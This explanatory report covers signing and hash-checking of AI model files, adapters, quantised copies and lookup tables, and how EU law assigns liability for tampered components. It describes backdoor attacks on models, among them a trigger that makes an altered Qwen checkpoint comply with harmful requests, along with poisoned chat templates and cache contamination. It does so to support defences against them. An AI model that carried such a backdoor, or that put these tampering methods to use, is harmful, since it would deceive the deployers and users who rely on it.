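Since 2025, publishers of AI models have had a standard way to record the trusted hashes an investigator would need. It catches the alterations researchers have tried, but it protects deployers only if the publisher signs the files and the deployers check them.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, published a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature sits in its own file beside the model, so a publisher can add one without changing the weights. The process has four steps:

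1. A program computes the hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. It can hash very large files in pieces.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest once with the publisher's private key.
4. Before loading the model, the deployer's program checks the signature, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest.

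In symbols, the publisher creates a manifest $M$ and a signature $\sigma$:

$$M=\{(p_1,H(f_1)),\dots,(p_n,H(f_n))\},\qquad \sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(M)$$

Here $p_i$ is a file's path, $f_i$ its contents, $H$ the hash function and $sk$ the private key. The deployer accepts the release only if $\sigma$ is valid for $M$ and every file on disk has the hash that $M$ lists for it.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates an integrity check on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. The check passed on the intact model and failed after the tester deleted one configuration file, although the weights were unchanged.

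If a publisher signs each file separately, users could mix signed files that don't belong together, as Red Hat points out. Signing the whole release as one block would prevent that, but after even a small change the publisher would have to hash everything again. With a manifest, which is a signed list of file hashes, the publisher hashes only the changed file again and signs the new list.

A manifest also lets a deployer check only the files it uses. This is convenient when a release contains the same weights in several formats, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). It is risky if the deployer leaves out a file that the software reads. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits a similar gap. Publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, while people keep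 editing templates and metadata afterward. Signing the entire release and checking it at the time of use would block the attack, but open model hubs rarely work that way. The malicious chat templates found on Hugging Face in November 2026 were in such loosely controlled files.

### Keys and the public log

OMS accepts a plain private key, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a company's own certificate authority or a public one, or "keyless" signing through Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signing tool can also use keys held in special hardware.

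With a plain key, the deployer has to know in advance which public key belongs to the publisher. An authority can confirm this by issuing a certificate, but anyone who steals the private key can sign in the publisher's name until somebody notices and revokes the certificate.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to sign models without long-lived keys. The signer first proves an identity, such as a work email account or an automated training job. Sigstore then issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and records the signature and certificate in a public log. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody is supposed to be able to remove them. The deployer's program checks that the signature is in the log, which works even after the certificate has expired.

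Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises publishers to watch the log for signatures in their name that they did not make. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can still obtain a valid certificate, so the log may reveal the takeover but does not prevent it.

A deployer also has to specify whose signature it expects. Anyone with an account can sign a model through Sigstore, including someone who has put a backdoor in it. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models therefore give the exact email identity and login service that the checking program should require.

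### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signed models carry a badge, and users can verify them with the open-source OMS tool. The instructions tell users to download NVIDIA's certificate from the company server that also handles the catalogue. An attacker who controlled that server might replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful deployer would save the certificate once and reuse it.

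IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google worked with Kaggle, its platform for data scientists, on a prototype that signs a model with the uploader's identity during upload and shows whether the signature is valid. This would help users tell Meta's real account from an imitation, but it would also put a valid signature on a model altered before upload. Google recommends signing during training and checking the signature before every use, and says this protects users only if the training systems are trustworthy.

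Hugging Face lets users sign commits, which are individual sets of changes to a model's files. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) counted these signatures and compared them with those on three software registries.

| Registry | Policy on signing | Share signed in 2023 | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java software) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
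| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with its own tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python software) | Discouraged, then removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | No position | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Among Hugging Face models with at least five commits, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits had a signature, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The site doesn't publish users' keys, and Schorlemmer and colleagues could not find out why a signature had failed, so some of the failures may have been harmless. Even a valid signature covers only one set of changes, and unsigned changes can come before or after it.

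These figures are three years old and predate OMS, for which there seems to be no comparable count. The explanation for them probably still applies, though. Major cyberattacks and new security standards had no measurable effect on how many people signed, but a registry's own rules had a large effect. If Hugging Face required signatures for popular models, that would probably increase signing more than warnings would.

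None of these studies counted how many users check a model's signature after downloading it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that adds this check to Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run services across groups of machines. Automating the check matters because a signature doesn't protect deployers who never check it.

### A test on an altered production model

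Fogel and colleagues tested a signed manifest against their own attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which made the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The manifest records the hash of every checkpoint file in an approved version of the model, and of any memory component that ships separately. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the hashes, and rejects the model if a file is missing, extra or different.

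The hash check accepted the full unmodified checkpoint. After the researchers installed their altered fusion parameters, it rejected the checkpoint and identified exactly the six tensors (blocks of weights) that the attack had changed. One test of this kind is reasonably convincing because a hash comparison has no threshold to tune.

Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier has the usual limits of signatures and cannot detect malice at the source, a stolen signing key, a break-in at the system that builds releases, or a change in memory after the check.

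The researchers also describe an attacker who alters the checkpoint files and signs them again, for instance through a malicious mirror site. The new signature would be valid, so the deployer would catch the change only by checking that the signer was the original publisher. The researchers planned to give their defence code only to reviewers of the paper, but a deployer can make much the same comparison with OMS.

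### Four changes to one release

Suppose a company runs version 1.1 of a model made up of four files: core weights, a lookup table, fusion parameters and an adapter from a volunteer. The company could check only the core weights, check only the table, or check all four files against a manifest for version 1.1. Assume the table check accepts any table the publisher has signed.

| What changes | Core weights only | Table only | Full manifest for version 1.1 |
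|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters 72 rows of the table | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Someone alters the fusion parameters | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Someone replaces the adapter with another of the same shape | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Someone installs the publisher's genuine table from version 1.0 | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Checking the core weights catches none of the changes, because those weights are the same in all four cases. Checking the table misses the kind of attack Fogel and colleagues carried out on Qwen, and it also misses the old table, because the publisher signed it. Only a list of the files that belong to one version rules out using the old table with a newer version's files. The old table might only give outdated answers, or it might contain a flaw that the publisher fixed in version 1.1.

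The company gets the results in the last column only if it examines the adapter, adds its hash to its own manifest and signs that manifest, because the publisher's manifest can't list an adapter that a volunteer made later. This protects the company if someone replaces the adapter afterwards, but not if the volunteer's original file contained a backdoor.

The example applies to releases that ship these parts separately and to community versions that split them up, but not to Qwen's official checkpoint, which stores them together.

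### How long the check takes

Checking a file means reading and hashing all of it. The largest component discussed so far is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's set of lookup tables, at 202.8 GB. Estimates of how long it would take to hash them vary widely depending on which published hashing speed is used.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that a CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an older 8.6 GB model. That is 0.33 GB per second, and at that speed hashing the tables would take about 10 minutes. The README file of Sigstore's signing tool gives 1.8 seconds to verify a 14 GB model, or 7.8 GB per second. At that speed, the tables would take about 26 seconds.

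The slower figure is the worst result among several hash functions. The faster one probably depends on hashing many parts of a file at once, and according to an early version of Sigstore's documentation, its benchmarks came from a single run. Verification would also take longer if the disk delivered less than 7.8 GB per second. Even a 10-minute wait is tolerable for a server that runs for weeks between restarts, but it is a bigger problem for a service that starts new copies of a model whenever demand rises.

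Gan and Ghodsi, of Purdue University, built Sentry to shorten this delay by hashing on the GPU, and presented it at the security conference CCS in 2025. Ordinary tools hash a file in main memory or on disk, and someone could alter it before it reaches the GPU. Some servers also load models from storage straight into GPU memory, so the main processor never handles the data. Sentry hashes the copy already in GPU memory, so it can also detect changes made before the file arrived there.

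The GPU hashes the weights with a Merkle tree, the kind of pairwise hashing that Zhou and colleagues use for retrieval indices. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of them at once, and then combines the results. This suits a GPU much better than the usual method, in which each step has to wait for the one before.

The fastest version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL using the SHA-3 hash function. Gains with SHA-256 were smaller because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Sentry needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL, compared with 8.6 GB for a version that first copied the whole model into one continuous block. Signing added about 9 milliseconds for a single hash of the model and up to 38 milliseconds when the signed record also listed a hash for each layer.

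Sentry can also check training data. With small batches, the check accounted for 13% of the time spent loading and preparing a set of images, or 41% when the main processor did the hashing.

All the tested models are small by current standards, with at most 1.6 billion parameters, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs. On the test machine, data from storage still passed through host memory, so Gan and Ghodsi did not measure the fully direct route. A large lookup table poses a different problem because it normally stays in host memory. The GPU in most of their tests had 48 GB of memory, so it would have had to load a 202.8 GB table in pieces, and the connection between host and GPU memory might then limit the speed.

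### Copies that the signature does not cover

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantised copy, in which someone has rounded the weights to fewer bits to save memory. The original publisher's signature does not match this copy, as with any repackaged file. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature only identifies them and does not show that the copy came from the original weights.

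A user could check a converted file by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether this is possible for 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face. None recorded all the information an outsider would need. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) seemed to be available, but not a description of the software environment used for the conversion.

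Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four Qwen repositories. Using only the published description, they matched one file exactly. After supplying two missing details, they matched seven on an ordinary PC and five on a computer with an ARM processor. One detail was the precision to which each part of the model had been rounded. The other was a compiler setting that lets a program combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. This tiny difference can change which rounded value the converter picks.

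When Liu and Tsai recomputed the calibration data from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. The median difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new data changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the converted model. Anyone who makes a quantised copy therefore has to publish the calibration file itself and its hash.

These results suggest that converted models can be checked exactly if their makers record a few more details. In a test of four formats, turning off the combined step made PCs and ARM machines produce matching results, with almost no loss of quality.

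Accepting small differences instead would be less safe. Liu and Tsai's statistical test could distinguish honest variation from randomly placed tampering only when the tampering affected more than roughly 0.2% of the weights, and it missed a targeted change to one part of the model. The fusion parameters that Fogel and colleagues altered make up 0.019% of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The studies used different models and kinds of change, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a useful backdoor can be too small for such a test to detect.

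### Tying an adapter or table to its base model

An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. If the base model's publisher updates those weights from $\mathbf{W}_1$ to $\mathbf{W}_2$, a user may run $\mathbf{W}_2+\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$, a model that nobody has tested, and the software will load it without a warning.

Public LoRA adapters usually come with an `adapter_config.json` file in the format of Hugging Face's PEFT library. It lists the adapter's rank, the matrices it changes and the name or path of the base model. The path is sometimes a folder on the author's computer, which others cannot access. An optional field gives the base model's revision, a specific saved version. If the author leaves this field blank, the software normally loads the current version. The format has no standard field for a hash of the base weights.

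Public descriptions on Hugging Face do not reliably identify a model's base model. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% of 1.92 million models there have a tag that names one. Many of the others may not need the tag because their makers trained them from scratch. The tag is also unsigned, and an uploader can name the wrong model by mistake or on purpose.

A signed manifest for the adapter could include the hash of the base model's manifest:

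$$M_{\text{adapter}}=\{(p,H(f_{\text{adapter}})),\ (\text{base},H(M_{\text{base}}))\}$$

The deployer's program would then refuse to combine the adapter with any other base model. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and makes it the second of three stages in adopting signatures, after basic file signing. OMS has a place for this kind of extra information, but support for it was not yet available when OpenSSF introduced the format.

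*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a similar record for quantised copies, containing the hashes of the original weights, the converted file and the conversion program, along with the largest error in each layer. The document proposed no equivalent for adapters. It was one person's draft for the IETF, an internet standards body, not an agreed standard, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

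Such a record is easy to write, but it is harder to decide what counts as the same base model. An author may train an adapter on the full weights, while most users load it on a quantised copy with a different hash. A rule that required an exact match would reject all of those copies. The author could list the hashes of several approved copies, though volunteers would soon publish others. Hashing each tensor separately would solve part of the problem. The community version of Qwen that moved the table into its own file could still match the original if the bytes of each tensor had stayed the same. Compressed tensors would not match, so somebody would have to repeat the conversion to check them, as Liu and Tsai did.

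Lookup tables also need to be linked to a specific version of the core weights, because the model learned to use its table during training and another table of the same size would give it the wrong content. When the table is part of the checkpoint, a full manifest provides this link automatically. For a table that ships separately, Fogel and colleagues propose a manifest that records which version of the core weights the table belongs to.

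### Components that are meant to change

A published hash is a poor test for a table that its owner corrects every week, because each correction makes the check fail. Fogel and colleagues argue that operators tend to guard the core weights closely but give routine write access to memory files, and that automatic table updates give attackers a convenient way in. This is plausible, but they did not survey real companies to confirm it.

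The owner can sign every new version, but rehashing 200 GB to record a few changed rows is wasteful. A Merkle tree avoids this. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, a 202.8 GB table has about 24.8 million blocks, and the tree above them has 25 levels. After one row changes, the owner rehashes one block and one pair of hashes at each level, about 26 hashes in all, then signs the new root hash.

Sentry also supports lattice hashing, which adds up the hashes of all the blocks and makes updates even simpler. In a toy example, three blocks have hashes of 31, 58 and 77, and the owner keeps only the last two digits of the sum. The sum is 166, so the hash of the table is 66. If the second block's hash changes to 12, the owner subtracts 58 from 66 and adds 12 to get 20. Adding up all three hashes again gives 120, which also ends in 20.

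A lattice hash turns each block into a long list of numbers and adds the lists together. Each block's hash includes its position so that nobody can swap two blocks unnoticed. The lists need to be long because an attacker can search for a set of blocks whose hashes add up to the required total. Sentry's are 64 bytes, which is probably too short to resist a determined attacker. The Merkle tree does not have this weakness.

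Signing an update with these methods takes little compute, but the signature does not show whether the update was legitimate. A deployer that keeps every change in a separate patch, as Wu's system does, can apply stricter rules to the patch, such as requiring approval from two people. Signed records for individual vectors in a retrieval index and checksums for cached blocks also keep each check small.

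An attacker could still restore an error that the owner has corrected by putting back an old table, since its signature remains valid. To prevent this, each manifest needs a version number, and the deployer's software has to remember the newest version it has accepted. Legitimately returning to an earlier version would then need a new signature.

With a tree of hashes, a server could check rows as the model reads them, which would detect changes made after loading. Huang and Liu measured about 3,000 rows per layer for one step. If each row is in a different block, the server has to hash about 25 MB for every layer that uses the tables. At the faster of the two speeds above, that takes roughly 3 milliseconds, plus the time for some 75,000 small hashes higher up the tree. This is a calculation that none of the studies here tested. The delay might well be too long for a fast service.

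Frequent updates also make stolen signing access harder to notice. A publisher that signs two releases a year can easily spot a third entry under its name in Sigstore's log. If an automated process signs a new table every hour, nobody will notice an extra entry unless another program compares the log with a separate list of approved updates.

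## How standards, law and practice divide responsibility

Signatures and public logs work only if someone is responsible for checking them. EU law has some of the most detailed rules on AI components. It sets broad duties on documentation, security and compensation, but does not explicitly require publishers to sign model files or deployers to compare hashes. Guidance, licences and hubs' terms of service cover some of what the law leaves out.

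These texts are evidence of what people must do or have promised to do, which can differ from what they do in practice. For example, Hugging Face lets users sign changes to a model, but hardly anyone did so in 2023.

### Which rules apply now

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI models and the systems that companies build from them. The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. The Product Liability Directive (2024) sets out who must compensate people injured by defective products. All three affect firms outside the EU that sell there.

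The AI Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Firms were due to comply with most of these rules from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the deadline. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system.

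| Rules | State on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and August 2028 for those in products that other EU laws already regulate |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Duty to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
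| Product Liability Directive | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both came out in 2026, so their developers do not have the extra time that older models get.

### What the publisher of a base model owes

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) interprets this definition to mean that a company that uploads its model to a repository hosted by another company is the provider. A hub therefore does not take on a provider's duties just by hosting files.

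The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the Act's four basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. None of these duties concerns what happens to the files after release. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the information for other firms covers the model's tasks, architecture, formats, integration needs and training data, so a provider could supply all of it without publishing any file hashes.

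Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence is open and the parameters are public. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or passing on the model or its components. A firm that released its core weights but kept its lookup table private would probably also lose the exemption, because the rows of the table are parameters too.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents, including theft of the weights. The cybersecurity requirement is the Act's clearest duty to protect a general-purpose model's files, but it falls on the provider, which does not control the infrastructure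 where a deployer keeps a downloaded copy.

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also ask a provider to recall a model, but a recall would help little if the fault were an altered table on one deployer's disk.

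### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

Adapters, converted files and edited tables are modifications of somebody else's model. The Act does not specify when the person who made the change takes on a provider's duties. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that the modification must have used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

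If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a third of a legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Training an adapter involves running the whole base model, so the compute per token is broadly similar to the original training. If a developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, the adapter's author would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion. An adapter trained on 50 million tokens would use about a hundred-thousandth of the threshold amount.

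Hardly any adapter will come close to the compute threshold. This is deliberate, because the European Commission wants developers to be able to build on existing models without heavy paperwork and expects them to become providers only in exceptional cases. Even then, they only have to document the change itself and the new training data. The threshold is also fairly easy to apply, whereas judging whether an adapter has "significantly" changed a model would take tests and arguments.

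Compute is a poor measure of harm from tampering. Fogel and colleagues disabled Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's refusals with a backdoor, and Cai and colleagues rewrote thousands of facts, both with far less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines call the compute figure only "indicative", so a lawyer could argue that removing a model's refusals changes its systemic risk significantly even if the tampering used less compute. However, the Commission's FAQ presents the figure as the deciding test. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

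An attacker would ignore a duty to document changes, so the threshold matters more for honest intermediaries. The volunteer who moved Qwen's table into a separate file probably has no duty under these rules to describe what changed. A user who merges an adapter into a base model and uploads the result probably has no such duty either. The original developer remains the provider of the original model, but the merged version may have no provider with duties for it.

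Control of the weights can also affect who counts as the modifier. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor, so the original provider may count as the modifier in such cases.

### Suppliers of components for high-risk systems

The AI Act deals with component makers most directly in Article 25, which concerns high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of such a system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A hospital software firm that buys an adapter could use the agreement to demand hashes, signing keys and notice of every update,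 although the article does not list any of these.

The article exempts third parties that publicly release tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. Recital 89, which explains the exemption, only encourages these developers to use model cards and similar documentation. Most openly licensed adapters on public hubs would therefore fall outside the duty. The exemption is sensible for volunteers, who would probably stop publishing if every user could demand technical help.

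The exemption depends on how someone packages a component. An adapter in its own file looks like a component, so an open licence exempts it. If the author merges the adapter into the base model and publishes the result, the same learned change becomes part of a general-purpose model, which is not exempt. No official text cited here settles whether a separate lookup table is a component or part of a model, since the table is stored separately but is useless without one particular set of core weights.

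Article 25 also poses a practical problem for open models, because their publishers are not exempt from it but usually have no contact with the firms that download their files. A licence is a written document that the user accepts, but it normally disclaims any duty to help instead of specifying what help the publisher will give. It is unclear whether a licence could count as the required agreement.

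CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the AI Act. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission was still writing guidelines on those roles in June. The Commission's AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms, which could be a good place for a standard clause on signed files.

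Article 25 also treats anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a finished high-risk system, or puts their own name on it, as its provider. The original provider then has to hand over documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. Replacing an adapter in a recruitment tool might be a substantial modification, depending on how much it changes the tool's behaviour.

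High-risk systems must also resist attacks. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, requires measures against poisoned training data and poisoned "pre-trained components used in training". Neither an adapter added after training nor a retrieval index fits that phrase well. The provision's opening sentence is broader and covers any attempt by an unauthorised third party to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that providers should take the underlying computing infrastructure into account. A table that a server keeps in host memory would probably fall within that wider duty.

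### Security duties and compensation

The Cyber Resilience Act covers more products than the high-risk rules do. It applies to software sold in the EU, including components sold separately, and to the remote servers a product needs to work. It generally does not cover services that people use only through a website.

Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including open-source components that nobody sells. They must also protect stored data, programs and settings from unauthorised changes, and keep a list of the software components in the product. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, the manufacturer must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it. The due diligence duty starts in December 2027. From then on, a firm that installed an unknown adapter without checking it would find it hard to defend that choice.

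The Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code. A program that loads an adapter is clearly software, but an adapter file contains learned numbers and a few settings, so it may not be. This uncertainty matters most for someone who sells an adapter on its own, since the duties of a firm that builds one into an app are clear enough. The Act treats hosting much as the AI Act guidelines do, so offering products on an open repository does not by itself count as placing them on the market.

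The Product Liability Directive applies after an injury. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a component whose defect made the product defective. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

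Several limits of the directive matter for model components:

- Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. A company whose chatbot gives wrong answers cannot use it to recover lost business.
- The directive leaves out free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer who puts such software into a product is still liable for its defects.
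- A component's maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, unless the cause was still within the maker's control.
- A manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because an attacker also contributed to the damage.

If a product is defective because it failed to protect or check its table, the deployer can't escape a claim by showing that a criminal altered the table. The deployer could try to recover the money from the attacker, but the attacker will often be unknown or unable to pay.

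### Guidance, licences and hub terms

Guidance is more specific than law about what to do, but it is voluntary. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, lists the main risks in products built on language models. Its supply chain entry mentions LoRA adapters and recommends using models from verifiable sources and checking signatures and file hashes. Its entry on poisoning covers altered training data and models. For vector stores, the list recommends detailed access controls, trusted sources and logs of what the system retrieved. It has no separate entry for lookup tables or cached activations.

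In May 2025 the US agencies NSA and CISA, with the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, published *AI Data Security*. The guidance advises organisations to record where data came from, use hashes to check it in storage and in transit, and sign every approved revision. It mainly covers data used to train and run AI systems, which clearly includes a retrieval index but, strictly speaking, not a lookup table. Still, if a table's owner keeps correcting it, signing each approved revision suits it better than signing it once at release.

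CoSAI gives the deployer the central role. In its paper on signing, users of a model first decide whether they trust the person or company making a claim about it, and only then check the signature. If a claim proves false, they can trust that source less in future. CoSAI argues that leaving the decision to users makes it easier to react to a compromised supplier and does not require strong formal systems. However, the person who installs an adapter may have no good basis for deciding whether to trust an unknown account.

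Licences put most of the risk on the user too. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models and adapters, offers the work "as is" and makes users responsible for judging whether it suits their purpose. It also requires anyone who passes on modified files to mark them as changed, but this helps a deployer only if the person who changed them is honest. Hugging Face's terms of service similarly make uploaders responsible for their content and offer no warranty.

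Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a disclaimer or other contract term to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. Between businesses, a disclaimer may well hold, subject to national law. A deployer that loses customers because of a bad adapter would therefore be unlikely to get compensation from a volunteer, and would need a paid contract with warranties to have a better chance.

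### Are lookup tables less well guarded than core weights?

Whether a deployer's checks are good enough depends partly on how its staff handle each file. Fogel and colleagues argue that companies treat the core weights as a high-trust file, protecting them with cryptographic checks and allowing few people to change them. They say memory files are grouped with caches, indices and configuration files, which have looser controls and are expected to change routinely. To tamper with memory files, an attacker would then need only the access that the company already grants for ordinary maintenance.

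They describe three ways this could happen. A company might keep its tables in cloud storage that allows frequent writes, and set the permissions wrongly. A hub might offer the table as a separate download and scan it for malware but not for changed behaviour. Or an automatic process might refresh the table regularly, and someone with access to the build system could redirect the updates without setting off an alarm.

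The paper's evidence consists of citations, and none of the cited works appears to measure who can write to lookup tables in real companies. For cloud storage, it cites a 2023 NSA and CISA advisory on common security mistakes, which predates production models with these tables by about three years. For its claim that memory files are handled more loosely, it cites the original Engram paper by Cheng and colleagues. For its claim that core weights are strongly protected, it cites a study of attacks on Hugging Face models and the Sentry paper. Neither work is good evidence that companies already check their weights, and the tiny number of valid signatures on Hugging Face suggests that many publishers of open models do little to make checking possible.

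Evidence from current models only partly supports the argument. Qwen's table ships inside the checkpoint, so someone who can alter the published table can alter the core weights too. Serving software makes separate working copies on disk or in host memory, and these are more promising targets because they are outside the files the publisher signed. Systems that update tables automatically are still mostly research prototypes.

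The group also claims that its attack needs strictly less access than attacks on the whole model. That may be true of a table in separate storage, but in the Qwen experiment the altered fusion parameters were inside the checkpoint files. The group describes an attacker rewriting and re-signing those files, and anyone who can do that can also change the core weights.

The argument is more convincing for components other than lookup tables. Retrieval indices change whenever documents do, the vector stores in Wanger's survey had no built-in check for altered vectors, and some servers accept new adapters while running. A survey of who can write to each kind of file, or an audit of permissions at a few dozen companies, would show whether the argument applies equally to lookup tables.

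### One app with parts from four parties

Suppose firm A publishes a base model with a lookup table. Volunteer B publishes an adapter that makes the model better at household repairs, and hub C hosts both. D sells a phone app that gives repair advice. It runs the model and adapter on its own servers, with an index of manuals and safety notices and a cache shared by all users. A customer follows the app's advice about wiring and gets an electric shock. An investigation finds that someone had tampered with one of the components.

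The app is not high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 25 does not require D to make agreements with its suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the app and probably D's servers, since the app cannot work without them. The Product Liability Directive covers the injury if the app came onto the market after 9 December 2026. The table applies these laws to each part. No court has tested any of this, because the directive does not yet apply.

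| Part | Who has to check it | Who may have to compensate the customer | Where the texts give no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's core weights and table | D, from December 2027; A has no duty to sign them | D, and A if the files were defective at release and A supplied them commercially | Whether a company's free release counts as commercial |
| B's adapter | D, from December 2027 | D; probably not B | Who must retest the adapter when A updates the base model |
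| C's copies of the files | Nobody, beyond C's own scans | D; probably not C | What C owes if an intruder alters files on C's servers |
| D's index | D | D | Whether someone who plants a misleading document owes anything |
| D's cache | D | D | Whether a paying user who contaminates it counts as unauthorised |

D is liable in every row, because the injured customer bought D's product. How much of the cost D can pass on depends on where the tampering happened. If someone inside A altered the table before A signed it, A is the maker of a defective component, provided the directive covers its free release. If someone altered it later, on a mirror site or D's disk, A can show that its files were sound when it released them. A signed manifest would be good evidence for A, and it would also show that D could have caught the change.

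D's position is weakest with the adapter. B works for free under an open licence, so the directive probably doesn't cover B, and the licence disclaims all liability. If B added the backdoor deliberately, D could sue under national law or go to the police, but D would first have to find out who B is. D could have tested the adapter, although no current test reliably finds a backdoor from an unknown source. It is therefore unclear how much checking counts as due diligence, and regulators will probably look at what other firms do.

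The hub (C) is in a stronger position than A or B, since it did not make the files and the customer never dealt with it. The case is harder if C's own security failed. As far as Hugging Face could tell, the July 2026 intrusion into its systems did not reach public models, but a similar one might. None of the product rules discussed here requires C to tell deployers that a file's hash has changed, even though C may be the only party that can see the change immediately. D could protect itself by saving the hash of the file it approved.

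D owns the index and the cache, so dividing the duties is simple, but some cases are still awkward. Someone who writes false repair advice on a public page that D indexes has published information, which a recital to the directive excludes from the definition of a product. A user who contaminates the shared cache, as in the HIJACKKV experiments, sends ordinary requests that D allows. If D's system were high-risk, it would be arguable whether that user was an "unauthorised third party". The answer would make little difference to D's duty to its customer, because an app that lets one user corrupt another's advice is probably defective either way.

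D has one general defence, which is to argue that the app merely gave wrong information. D could cite a 2021 ruling in which the Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that bad health advice in a column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive explicitly covers AI systems, and a customer would reply that the software malfunctioned. Courts have not yet decided whether to treat a chatbot like the newspaper or like malfunctioning software.

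The texts cover combinations of components worst. Two adapters that each look harmless can cause harm together, and an adapter trained for one version of A's model can misbehave on the next. In such cases, it may be that neither A nor B made a defective component. The customer could still claim against D, but no text discussed here requires A to warn adapter authors about an update or B to say which model versions its adapter suits, so D is left to test the combinations.

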